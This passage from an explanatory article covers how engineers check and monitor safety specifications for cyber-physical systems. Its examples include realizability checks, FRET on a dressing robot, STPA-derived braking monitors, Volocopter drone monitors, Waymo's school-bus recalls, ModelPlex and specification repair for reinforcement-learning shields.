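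The result depends heavily on the rule about driving at 20 metres per second. Without that rule, a car with a reaction time of half a second could obey the others by never exceeding 9 metres per second (about 32 kilometres per hour), or by staying parked. A specification can therefore pass a realizability check even if it leaves out the purpose of the car.

Engineers can also make the rules realizable by adding an assumption:

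□( new obstacle → d ≥ 35 ) → guarantees

where d is the distance at which the obstacle appears. The car can stop within 35 metres, as before, so the controller can now always win. But the repair works only on paper. Children still run out from behind parked vans 10 metres ahead, and none of these checks tests whether the assumption is true. The assumption that no obstacle ever appears would pass just as well. In general, the more an assumption rules out, the easier the rules are to realize, which makes a strong assumption tempting when a check fails. At least the assumption is now in writing.

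Checking realizability also takes a lot of computation. For linear temporal logic the problem is *2EXPTIME-complete*, so in the worst case the running time grows roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the specification. That is about 4 billion steps if n is 5, and about 18 billion billion if n is 6. Most practical tools therefore accept only certain kinds of formula or split the requirements into smaller groups.

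### NASA's tool and a dressing robot

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) takes the second approach. Engineers write requirements in restricted English, such as "Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped". FRET translates them into temporal logic and checks whether they are realizable. According to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), FRET can also translate them for Copilot, which generates runtime monitors, so an error in a requirement can end up in a monitor.

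*Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) describes using FRET on a robot that helps people get dressed. The team started with 146 requirements in ordinary English and ended up with 117 distinct formal ones. This took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot.

The check failed to finish on three groups of safety requirements and found four groups that no system could meet from the first moment. Chakraborty and colleagues found similar errors in other categories and think the requirements specify too little about the robot's starting state.

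The check also found a real conflict. One requirement was for the robot to confirm an ambiguous or risky command immediately. Another was for it to use more than one kind of input before confirming an incomplete spoken command. If a command is both ambiguous and incomplete, the robot can't meet both requirements. Chakraborty and colleagues rewrote the first requirement and ran the check again, but they don't report the result.

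A specification can be realizable even if its numbers are poorly chosen. The English requirements called for corrective action "in a timely manner" and for detecting possible collisions "with a high level of accuracy." These became 30 seconds and a probability of at least 0.9, based on the expert's laboratory experience. The check ignores probabilities, so its result would have been the same with 0.5. It also cannot show whether 30 seconds is too long for someone with an arm stuck in a sleeve.

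Translation also lost part of a requirement. The robot was supposed to listen for the user's speech while it was talking, and to stop talking if the user spoke. Both requirements became the same formula, which roughly requires the robot to stop talking when it detects speech. A robot that never listens satisfies this formula because it never detects speech. The duplicate formula was a clue, but identifying what is missing requires the original English.

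### Changing something on purpose

A specification can pass all these checks and still leave out half of what the system does. *Coverage* measures how much of the system's behaviour the rules constrain. Rozier notes that researchers have defined coverage in many ways, and that engineers have used it successfully on the requirements for an aeroplane's control system.

One way to measure coverage is *mutation*, in which engineers change the system and verify it again. If the changed system still passes, the rules don't constrain the part the engineers changed. For example, they could delay the car's brakes by a minute. The car would still pass the braking rule with no deadline, which exposes the error that the satisfiability check missed.

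Fonseca and colleagues used such a change to show that IronFleet's specification was missing a requirement about repeated requests. The checks on formulas alone would not have found this omission. The method worked because the program already contained the safeguard that the specification should have required.

Engineers can also alter the rule, as the vacuity check does when it replaces part of a formula with "false". Changing a number can be useful too. Suppose an engineer lowers the braking threshold from 35 metres to 30 and replays a thousand recorded drives. If every verdict stays the same, the recordings provide no evidence that 35 is better than 30.

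Mutation produces false alarms, since changing the colour of a dashboard light will probably, and correctly, leave every safety verdict the same. It can also alter only what someone has already put into the system or the rules, so it cannot change anything about oncoming vehicles if neither mentions them.

### The hours before the check

Preparing a specification for these tools usually takes much longer than running them. For a model-checking study of an automated air traffic control system, Rozier reports more than 100 person-hours of work on the inputs and less than 10 hours of computing. In a follow-on study with many possible designs, the inputs took over 1,000 person-hours. The software then ran 1,620 checks of about five minutes each, or 135 hours. The inputs included models of the system as well as its specification, so these figures overstate the time needed to write the rules alone.

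Translating the requirements also took Bosch substantial effort, which it considered acceptable. Once the formal version existed, engineers could usually add a change in minutes and rerun the checks. This makes the checks more attractive for a product whose requirements change often than for one that needs a single review.

### Back to the braking rule

These checks would catch some of the errors in the braking rule but not others:

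| Error | Would a check find it? |
|---|---|
| No deadline for braking | Yes, mutation would, if someone tries a late brake |
| A condition of d = 35 that the readings skip | Yes, a vacuity check on recorded drives would |
| Brakes assumed to work as on a dry road | No, because the formula is just as consistent with the wrong number |
| An outdated distance reading | Only if the model includes the sensor's delay |
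| No mention of oncoming vehicles | Only if the model includes such vehicles and another rule forbids hitting them |
| Braking that causes a rear-end collision | Only if the model includes traffic behind and another rule forbids the collision |

The checks are good at finding contradictions and rules that have no effect. They can find a missing hazard only if it appears somewhere outside the faulty rule, such as in a model, another requirement or the program itself. Chakraborty and colleagues had requirements for loss of tracking and collisions because other researchers had already analysed the hazards of robot-assisted dressing, not because FRET discovered those hazards.

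After a seminar in September 2025, Chechik, Kang and colleagues wrote in *Specification Engineering* (2025) that little is understood about what makes a specification correct or how to validate it against what its users intended.

Whether a realizability check finds a conflict between rules can depend on how the model says pedestrians behave. Suppose an engineer had combined Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking with a rule never to hit a pedestrian. The check would have found the conflict if the model allowed people to step into the road anywhere. But the same rules could have passed if the model allowed people to cross only at crosswalks, because the car could have slowed down before each one.

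## How can hazards nobody wrote down be found?

A model that assumes pedestrians cross only at crosswalks stays wrong until someone realizes that they also cross elsewhere. Engineers can look for such gaps on paper before they build anything, then in tests, and later in reports from vehicles in service. Each later source is closer to reality, but a gap found later has had more chances to cause harm.

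### Starting from parts or from commands

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers list a system's components and the ways each could fail, then work out what each failure would do to the whole system. They usually score each failure by how severe its effect is, how often it is likely to happen and how easily someone would notice it, and deal with the worst combinations first.

For the braking monitor, the list would include the distance sensor, with failures such as "no reading", "frozen reading" and "late reading". A late reading makes the car brake too late, so the engineers might add a rule that rejects old readings. But the list would not reveal the hazards from the oncoming van, the wet road or the lorry behind, because in those cases no part of the car has failed. Even the speed sensor on a locked wheel is working properly, since the wheel really has stopped.

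FMEA also depends on a good list of failures. The manufacturer's analysis of the sensor unit on Qantas flight 72 included no failure that produced frequent spikes.

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which Leveson developed, starts from the commands. Engineers decide which losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of what controls what, and ask how each command could do harm. There are four ways:

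| How a command can do harm | Example for "brake" |
|---|---|
| It doesn't come when the car needs it | A van drifts into the lane, but the rule covers only stationary obstacles |
| It comes when it shouldn't | The radar picks up an overhead sign while a lorry is close behind |
| It comes too early or too late | The road is wet, but the alarm still comes at 35 metres |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The wheels lock, the measured speed drops to zero, and the car releases the brakes |

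An engineer who doesn't already know what is wrong with the braking rule still has to think of the van when filling in this table. But the first row at least prompts the engineer to look for situations in which every part works and the car still fails to brake.

The next step in STPA is to find what could cause each harmful command, and this can be as hard as listing failures. Airbus had foreseen the dangerous nose-down command on flight 72, but not the pattern of spikes that caused it.

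The argument for STPA sounds convincing, but the evidence that it finds more hazards is weaker. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2019) applied both methods to the same forward collision avoidance system and got similar results. One system is too few to settle which method finds more. Because the two start from very different questions, using both seems sensible if there is time.

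### From a loss to a monitor rule

Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022), in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, used STPA to write monitor rules for a simulated emergency braking system. They derived one of the rules roughly as follows:

1. The loss to prevent is death or injury in a collision.
2. An unsafe gap to the object ahead is a hazard that could lead to this loss.
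3. In the diagram of the system, the emergency braking controller sends a command to the brakes. It also sends a status number to the speed controller, which operates the throttle. The number is 0 if the emergency system isn't braking, and 1, 2 or 3 for increasingly hard braking.
4. It is unsafe for the speed controller to keep the throttle open while the emergency system brakes.
5. This can happen if the braking controller brakes but leaves the status at 0.
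6. A monitor should therefore check that the status is not 0 whenever the braking controller brakes.

Translated into temporal logic from the formal language that Gautham and colleagues used, and with D as a chosen limit, the rule is

□( deceleration > D → status ≠ 0 )

The team then deliberately caused this fault in the simulation. The car braked and accelerated at the same time, and after four seconds the gap had shrunk to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4. The monitor with this rule detected the fault well before that.

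The team had derived two other monitors from different causes of the same unsafe action, but both missed it. One checked that the speed controller released the throttle whenever the status was not 0. The status stayed at 0, so this rule never applied. The other checked that messages arrived on time, and they did.

In a second test, the team flooded the car's internal network with extra messages, so that distance and speed readings reached the braking controller late. This time the monitor on the network raised the first alarm. A monitor that checked the braking decision detected the problem much later.

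Even a carefully derived rule can go wrong when someone connects it to the car. "Deceleration" in the formula means the deceleration that the braking controller commands. If an engineer used the car's measured deceleration instead, the open throttle could keep the value below D, and the rule would be vacuous in the case it was written for. It would also cause a false alarm whenever a driver braked hard without the emergency system. D also has to be lower than the gentlest of the three braking levels, or the monitor will not cover that level.

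These tests are good evidence that the rules detect the injected faults. But the team injected only faults it had already thought of, so the tests provide no evidence about hazards the analysis missed.

### A drone monitor, from log files to flight

A monitor can also be tried out in conditions that its designers control less and less. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, describe a three-year project with Volocopter, a German maker of electric aircraft. They wrote rules in RTLola, the language from the barometer example, and tested the resulting monitors in up to four stages:

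| Stage | What the monitor works with | What the stage can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Log files | Recordings that satisfy or violate the rule | A formula that gives the wrong verdict |
| Software simulation | Simulated aircraft systems and surroundings | Errors in timing, most of which don't show up in log files |
| Hardware simulation | The aircraft's own computers, with replayed flights | Further delays, and a monitor that needs too much computing power |
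| Test flight | The real aircraft, ground station and environment | Effects that the simulations left out |

One monitor had to identify the phase of a flight, partly by checking whether the rotors' average speed was high enough to count as "on". Because sensors report at different rates, the monitor could easily compare a new reading with an old one. The specification therefore used how often each condition had held over the last second. The simulations tested whether this worked when readings arrived out of step.

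Another rule required a remote-control computer to switch to its secondary controller within 200 milliseconds of losing the main one. A recording with two entries per second can't show whether the switch took 150 milliseconds or 250, so this error could pass the first stage and appear only in the second or third.

The flight-phase monitor reached a test flight on the VoloDrone, a cargo drone that carries up to 200 kilograms. Not every monitor reached a test flight, but each went through at least two stages. During the flight, the monitor sent its output to the ground station and did not control the drone. This is an easy way to count false alarms before letting a monitor land an aircraft by itself.

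Most of these rules could not reveal an unknown hazard, because their requirements came from flight engineers and aviation standards. The flight-phase monitor is a partial exception. It marked moments in old flight logs that did not clearly belong to any phase, so that engineers could look at them. Like the wheel-speed check that stopped Cruise's car, it can draw attention to a situation that nobody has listed.

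Baumeister and colleagues kept each specification unchanged after the log-file stage, because a change would have invalidated the earlier tests. Their main finding was that the specifications stayed stable, while the connections to the monitor needed new work at every stage. Perhaps the log files had already exposed the bad rules, or the later stages may have been better at exposing bad connections than missing hazards, but the study doesn't include enough detail to tell.

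A test covers only what happens during it. Schirmer (2026), one of the researchers on the Volocopter project, notes in the thesis *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* that testing examines scenarios selected in advance and that covering every possible scenario is infeasible.

### How many clean miles are enough?

In normal operation, nobody has to select the scenarios, but a rare hazard may not show up for a very long time.

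Suppose a certain kind of crash happens at random, at an average rate of λ per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with n clean miles is usually taken to be the one at which this probability is 5 per cent:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

After one million clean miles, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate is still three per million miles. To rule out a rate of one per 100 million miles, which is slightly below the US traffic death rate, a company needs about 300 million clean miles.

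Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that autumn, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. At that pace, driving 300 million miles takes almost three years. If one crash happens during those miles, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the company needs roughly 470 million miles.

The problem is worse for aircraft. Volocopter's target was no more than one failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this through flight testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

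The formula also assumes that all miles are alike, which makes the company's evidence look stronger than it is. A mile on an empty freeway doesn't test how a car behaves around school buses. Software updates also weaken the evidence from earlier miles, because they can introduce new hazards. If cars running a release drive two million miles a week for eight weeks without an event, the upper bound on that release's event rate is still about one per five million miles. That bound is too high to rule out a crash as rare as Cruise estimated its San Francisco crash to be.

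Near misses and traffic violations are usually much more common than crashes, so a company that counts them can notice a bad rule long before it shows up in crash statistics.

### Waymo and the school buses

When an American school bus lets children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. Other drivers generally have to stop and stay stopped. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop or slow down for these buses and then drive on too early.

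Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) blames a conflict between two sensible rules. The cars were supposed to wait for a school bus, but they were also supposed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. In a reconstruction (Waymo has published no such formulas), the rules were

□( stop signal → ¬move )

□( impeding → move )

Here "impeding" means that the software has determined that the car is in a priority vehicle's way. A car that is impeding a bus whose stop signal is on cannot obey both rules. The second rule had been in the software for some time without causing this problem. A release dated 20 August then changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that release, the software sometimes determined that a waiting car was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off.

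The rule stayed the same, but one of its symbols had in effect changed meaning. A consistency check could have found the conflict earlier if the model had allowed "stop signal" and "impeding" to both be true. An engineer might well have left out that combination, since a car that stops for a school bus is not normally in the bus's way.

Waymo's fleet monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. In October, its engineers investigated why cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. The company updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, for 3,067 vehicles, in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

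At two million miles a week, 12 citations in about seven weeks is roughly one per 1.2 million miles. An absence of collisions over the same 14 million or so miles could show only that they happened less often than about once in five million miles. The violations were much more informative and let Waymo find the conflict before it injured anyone. One car in Austin, Texas, had stopped briefly, then driven on while a student was crossing the street, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

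But Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the update. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations by 24 November, when Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked Waymo about them in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. The district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

One of these later cases, on 12 January 2026, had a different immediate cause: a remote assistant's error. The car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms (NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

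This case would have satisfied a rule like the one suggested for Cruise's car, which was to wait until a person clears it to move. Trusting the person's answer is also an environment assumption.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to the filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified in its earlier evaluation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The total number of incidents is confidential.

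Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. It also said that it would answer NHTSA's questions and that it welcomed further discussion of how recalls should work for software that companies can keep updating (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

The fix may have helped even though a majority of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query, including roughly nine months of school. If the fix had cut the monthly rate by three-quarters, slightly more than half of the incidents would still have come after it. Growth in the fleet and closer attention from schools could have increased the later count further. But the recall did not end the problem, since incidents continued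 after it.

Waymo's reply is hard to evaluate for a similar reason. A citation requires someone to record the violation and issue a ticket, and few school buses run in summer. The number of stopped school buses the cars encountered would be more useful. If the cars had waited correctly at 3,000 in a row, for instance, the bound of 3/n would put the failure rate below one in 1,000.

Nobody has established why the later incidents happened. The cars may still have had a bad rule, failed to recognise the signals, or received wrong answers from remote assistants, and the causes may differ between incidents. The NTSB is also investigating. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

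Austin's school district proposed a remedy that doesn't depend on the cause. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road on school-day mornings and afternoons, when the buses run. This would make "no stopped school buses" a fairly safe environment assumption until someone finds the right rule, but it would also take the cars out of service when many people want a ride.

### What the standards require

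Two standards deal directly with hazards that are missing from a specification. ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, addresses the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers harm that a vehicle can cause even though nothing in it has broken, for example because the specification is incomplete or a sensor can't cope with low sun. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

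Under ISO 21448, manufacturers classify scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. They have to look for conditions that could trigger harm, change the design to deal with the hazardous scenarios they know, and provide evidence that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. They also have to keep watching for new hazards once the vehicles are in use. The evidence about unknown scenarios is the hardest to provide, because it takes a very large number of miles without an incident to show that harm is rare.

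UL 4600, which Koopman helped write, is a 2020 standard for autonomous products, mainly vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The standard contains long lists of topics that the safety case has to address, but doesn't prescribe a design or number of test miles. A company that leaves out a topic has to justify the omission to an independent assessor.

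UL 4600 also requires *safety performance indicators*, which measure whether the claims in the safety case still hold. For example, a company might claim that its cars drive past fewer than one in 10,000 stopped school buses, and check this against the fleet's record. If the actual rate is higher, the claim is false, even if no one has been hurt and every monitor has worked as specified, and the company has to find out why. This indicator works only if someone thought to count school buses, but a broader one, such as all traffic citations, could reveal some hazards that nobody listed.

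Waymo's other recalls show that hazards found in operation can be ordinary. In May 2026 it recalled 3,791 driving systems that could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads (NHTSA (2026)). In June it recalled 3,871 that could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed (NHTSA (2026)). In November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some entered closed freeway lanes and others failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

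Someone working from a list of road hazards could probably have written down floods, roadworks and police officers in an afternoon. The cars that drove into water slowed down first, which suggests that the software detected something ahead but responded wrongly.

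## Can a monitor notice that its assumptions have failed?

When engineers write an assumption down, they can have a monitor check it. For the braking rule, the monitor would compare the car's actual deceleration with the deceleration assumed in the rule. This can reveal a wet road without a water sensor, but not necessarily early enough to help.

### Comparing measurements with a model

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that a safety proof applies to the real system only as far as its model fits that system. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for building monitors that check this fit from a proof. It turns the model into a condition that a computer can check on each pair of successive measurements.

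Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. The controller sets the flow f, which is negative when the tank drains, and runs again after at most ε seconds. Suppose the level was x at the last measurement and is x′ now, t seconds later. With m as the maximum level, the monitor checks that

- −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε
- x′ = x + f·t
- 0 ≤ t ≤ ε, and neither level is below zero

The first line limits the controller. If the tank has room for one more litre and the controller runs every two seconds, it may let in at most half a litre per second. The second line checks whether the water behaves as the model predicts, so a leak or a stuck valve violates it.

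Software derives this condition automatically. It starts with the question of whether any run of the model leads from the first measurement to the second, then simplifies that question until only arithmetic remains. Mitsch and Platzer proved that if the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of measurements passes, the system is safe at the latest measurement. This holds because each passing pair is a move the model could have made, and the original proof shows that no sequence of such moves leads to an overflow.

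A monitor that checked only whether the level was below the maximum would raise its alarm only after the tank had overflowed. In a simulation with measurements every two seconds, a small unexpected inflow began at second 12, and the full condition failed at second 14, early enough for the fallback response to prevent an overflow. A monitor that checked only the controller's commands would have missed the inflow, because the commands were fine.

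### The wet road and the oncoming van

A monitor can detect a failed assumption too late to prevent a collision, as the braking car shows. On the wet road, the brakes take effect when the car is 25 metres from the obstacle and moving at 20 metres per second. A tenth of a second later, its speed should have dropped by 0.8 metres per second but has dropped by only 0.4, so the monitor can detect the bad road from its first pair of measurements. By then the car has about 23 metres left and needs 48 to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second, the same speed as without the extra check.

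Measuring more often wouldn't help much, because the road's grip affects the measurements only when the car tries to brake harder than the grip allows. If the driver brakes gently on the same road, at 3 metres per second squared, the car slows at the full 3. The car could drive in the rain all day without a mismatch, until an emergency requires 8 metres per second squared and the road allows only 4.

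The assumption that obstacles are stationary is much easier to check. If it holds, the distance shrinks only by how far the car travels, which is 2 metres in a tenth of a second. With the van coming the other way at 10 metres per second, the distance shrinks by 3 metres. If the sensor picks up the van at 100 metres, the mismatch appears at 97, well before the 65 metres at which the car has to start braking. This check works even if nobody listed oncoming vehicles as a hazard.

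An assumption therefore needs checking before safety depends on it, and checking the brakes takes deliberate effort. When rain starts, the car could brake hard for a moment on an empty stretch of road. It could also assume a deceleration of 4 whenever the wipers are on, which raises the threshold from 35 metres to 60.

Mitsch and Platzer's *prediction monitor* works similarly to the wiper rule. It checks whether a command would stay safe until the next control cycle even if the physics deviated from the model by a stated amount. That amount is a new assumption, but such an assumption is unavoidable because no controller can guarantee safety if the real system may deviate from the model without limit.

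### A robot in front of an obstacle

Mitsch and Platzer also generated monitors from models of cars, trains and robots, but did not test them on real vehicles. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) tested the method on a small wheeled robot with a laser distance sensor. The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove towards it at up to 25 centimetres per second. The monitor let it keep driving only if the obstacle was at least about 5.5 centimetres away, the distance the robot could cover at full speed before the next check.

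One of the two controllers was deliberately faulty and sped up near the obstacle. The monitor rejected its command about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped with about 2.6 centimetres to spare. The other controller was correct and caused no violations. The robot also stopped in time when the obstacle moved towards it.

These are good results for an easy case. The robot can stop from full speed within about 2.5 centimetres, so a late alarm does little harm. Bohrer and colleagues also used a loose check on the surroundings, which required only that enough distance remained for the rest of the control cycle. Distance readings could be off by 3 centimetres, so requiring the exact predicted distance would have caused constant false alarms. A similarly loose check on a car would raise no alarm about a van 97 metres away.

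The safety proof covers the fallback when the controller is at fault. If the surroundings violate the model, the fallback is only a best effort. Bohrer and colleagues write that it kept the robot safe in simulations with hostile obstacles and large disturbances, but a figure caption in the same paper describes collisions in such cases.

They also proved that the machine code implements the monitor correctly, including its rounding of numbers. The proof covers some of the gaps where Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in verified software, but it still assumes that the code reading the sensor returns the true distance.

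### Missions that fail without anyone knowing

An assumption can also fail without a crash or any other visible sign. Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues, in *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*, call this a *silent mission failure*. Suppose a drone looking for a missing person has to photograph every part of an area. The software that plans its route treats a zone as searched once the drone has flown there and taken a picture. If a gust tilts the drone during the exposure, the picture misses part of the zone, but the software still counts the zone as searched, and the operator may conclude that the person isn't there.

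For such a mission, Gorostiaga and colleagues wrote a monitor that checks whether the drone stays close to its target and within about three degrees of level the whole time the camera is capturing an image. It also measures how far the drone strays into any no-fly zone. They ran it on recordings of real flights after landing, which is too late to correct the flight but early enough to send the drone out again.

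Their second monitor gives advance warning by repeatedly simulating the rest of the route from the drone's current position and the wind. If the drone is going to pass too far from the centre of its target, it tries again. If it is going to miss the target completely, it moves on to the next one. If it drifts too far, it abandons the mission and lands.

In a simulated drone patrol with steadily rising wind, the predicted error on one leg grew to more than 100 metres. The system calculated new routes until it found one that would reach the target, and later sent the drone home when the wind became too strong. The braking car has no such early check. The check works for the drone because wind affects it throughout the flight, while poor grip affects a car mainly when it brakes hard.

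### Repairing the specification during operation

Detecting a failed assumption doesn't determine how the system should act afterward. One proposal is to have software write a new specification. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to shields, which block a learning program's unsafe actions. GR(1) is a restricted form of temporal logic in which a specification consists of assumptions and guarantees. The restriction makes computing a controller or shield much faster than with full temporal logic.

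One of their two test environments is a simulated mine with a pump. The pump must run after the water gets high, and must be off after methane appears, because it could ignite the gas. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the method works as follows:

1. A monitor detects the broken assumption, and the system pauses.
2. Software weakens the assumption until it fits what has just happened.
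3. A second program checks whether the specification is still realizable.
4. If it isn't, the software weakens the guarantees too.
5. It builds a new shield from the result.

In the mine, the new rule was to pump when the water is high *and there is no methane*. Over ten runs, learning programs with the adaptive shield always met the specification, both in training and after the assumption failed. With a fixed shield that enforced both original rules, they met it in training but never afterwards.

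The second environment was Seaquest, a video game in which a submarine rescues divers. The specification assumed a constant rate of oxygen use, but once training was over, the researchers made oxygen run out twice as fast below a certain level. The repaired specification kept the rule that the submarine must never run out of oxygen but dropped the goal of reaching some of the divers. Shields built on the old oxygen rate failed, while the adaptive shield kept the submarine supplied with oxygen.

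The perfect scores need careful interpretation because Georgescu and colleagues count a run as successful if it meets the *repaired* guarantees. A mine that floods while methane keeps the pump off can therefore count as a success. The researchers also wanted high water always to clear eventually, but they had to assume that the methane repeatedly goes away for long enough to pump. If the methane never does, the mine can stay flooded without violating the specification.

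Repair doesn't solve the problem of late detection either. With 23 metres left on the wet road, no controller can avoid the obstacle, so the method could make the braking specification realizable again only by weakening the guarantee that the car won't hit it. Georgescu and colleagues also acknowledge that repairs can become slow for large specifications, and a car travelling at 20 metres per second keeps moving while the software looks for a better rule.

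### A repair that gives too much away

Several repairs may fit the same event, and some weaken the specification more than necessary. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) gives the example of an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two components may use a shared data bus on a chip. The arbiter must eventually grant every request, but it must never give both components access at once, or give either one access while a user has locked the bus. The specification assumes that nobody ever locks the bus.

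Then somebody does. An earlier repair method, on which the mine's shield builds, deletes the assumption and also the rule against granting access while the lock is on. The new specification is realizable, but the lock no longer has any effect. Georgescu and colleagues give two repairs that keep all the guarantees. One assumes only that the bus is unlocked again and again:

□◇ unlocked

The arbiter then waits until the lock is released. This repair is sensible because it requires from the user only what the arbiter needs to do its job.

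The other repair assumes that the bus is unlocked whenever a component has access:

□( access → unlocked )

The assumption in this repair is logically equivalent to the rule against granting access during a lock, □( ¬unlocked → ¬access ). The repaired specification therefore assumes what the arbiter is supposed to guarantee. If the arbiter grants access during a lock, it makes its own assumption false, and under the plain "if … then" reading it no longer has to meet any guarantee. Counting how many guarantees a repair keeps would not reveal this.

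### Who may approve a weaker guarantee?

The shield repair runs without human approval. That is harmless in a video game, and sometimes there may be no time to ask anyone. But weakening a guarantee means accepting a risk, and the formulas don't contain enough information to decide whether to accept it. In the mine, the software could equally have kept the rule about high water and allowed the pump to run in methane. Which rule to relax depends on whether anyone is underground and how fast the water is rising, and the specification has no variables for either.

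Engineers could reasonably set the priorities before the system goes into service. They could mark some guarantees, such as the submarine's oxygen rule, as ones that software may never weaken, and list acceptable weaker versions of the others. If no permitted repair works, the system switches to a fallback response and calls a person. Software could still weaken assumptions without asking as long as every guarantee stays the same, but the second arbiter repair shows that someone should review those changes afterwards.

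Asking a person during operation works only if the system can wait safely and the person has the right information. Waymo's remote assistant got even a yes-or-no question about a school bus wrong. An operator given ten seconds to approve a changed formula would probably do no better, because people judge formulas badly even without time pressure. A question such as "May the mine flood while there is methane?" would be much easier to answer.

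### Missing and noisy readings

All these monitors depend on the data they receive. In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) distinguish four ways a trace can go wrong before it reaches the monitor, and develop a logic for working out which rules the monitor can still judge reliably. In practice, messages from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive in the wrong order, and engineers have had to adjust monitors by hand because data from drones was missing.

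The effect depends on the rule. The table compares Goodloe's five-metre rule with a check that the car loses 0.8 metres per second between readings:

| What happens to the readings | "Distance is always at least 5 metres" | "Speed drops by 0.8 between readings" |
|---|---|---|
| One goes missing | Can hide a violation | Can hide weak brakes |
| One arrives twice | No effect | False alarm |
| Two arrive in the wrong order | No effect on the final verdict | False alarm |
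| One has a wrong value | Can hide or create a violation | Can hide or create a mismatch |

A missing reading can be particularly misleading. If the monitor assumes that readings are a tenth of a second apart and one is lost, the car on the wet road slows by 0.8 metres per second between the readings before and after the gap. That matches the slowing predicted for a tenth of a second on a dry road. The ModelPlex condition avoids this because it uses the measured time between readings and fails if the gap is too long.

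Ordinary measurement error delays detection. Suppose each speed reading can be off by 0.3 metres per second, so the difference between two readings can be off by 0.6. To avoid false alarms, the monitor has to ignore shortfalls of up to 0.6, and it is guaranteed to detect the wet road only once the true shortfall exceeds 1.2. That takes 0.3 seconds of hard braking, during which the car covers almost six metres.

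Mitsch and Platzer account for sensor error and clock drift by including limits on both in the model. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the system's true state. In *Monitor-Validity Failures*, Liao (2026) describes how changes to the surrounding software can leave a monitor running without the data it needs.

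### Assumptions that nobody stated

A monitor can't check an assumption that appears in neither the specification nor the model. An *out-of-range detector* partly addresses this by raising an alarm when readings differ from any encountered during design or testing. It relies on a record of normal readings, so its designers don't have to predict what might go wrong.

Such a detector would have helped in some of the earlier cases. The 50.6° angle of attack on Qantas flight 72 is far outside the normal range for an airliner in cruise. If a car's wheels lock and its measured speed drops from 20 metres per second to zero within a tenth of a second, the reading is physically impossible. A detector could also have flagged how often Uber's software changed its classification of the woman in Tempe.

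In other cases, a detector for abnormal readings would have done little. When Waymo's cars drove past school buses, the speeds and distances were probably all ordinary, and the fault was in how two rules combined. A detector that receives only speed and distance also can't detect poor grip on a wet road. ispace's lunar lander had a check for abnormal altitude readings, which made it reject a working sensor.

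False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. Suppose it checks 20 signals ten times a second, and the accepted range for each signal covers 99.99 per cent of normal readings. It will still flag a normal reading about every 50 seconds. Engineers can widen the ranges or require an abnormal value to persist before the alarm sounds. But a detector that waits can miss short faults, like the spikes on flight 72.

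## Can language models write specifications that say what was meant?

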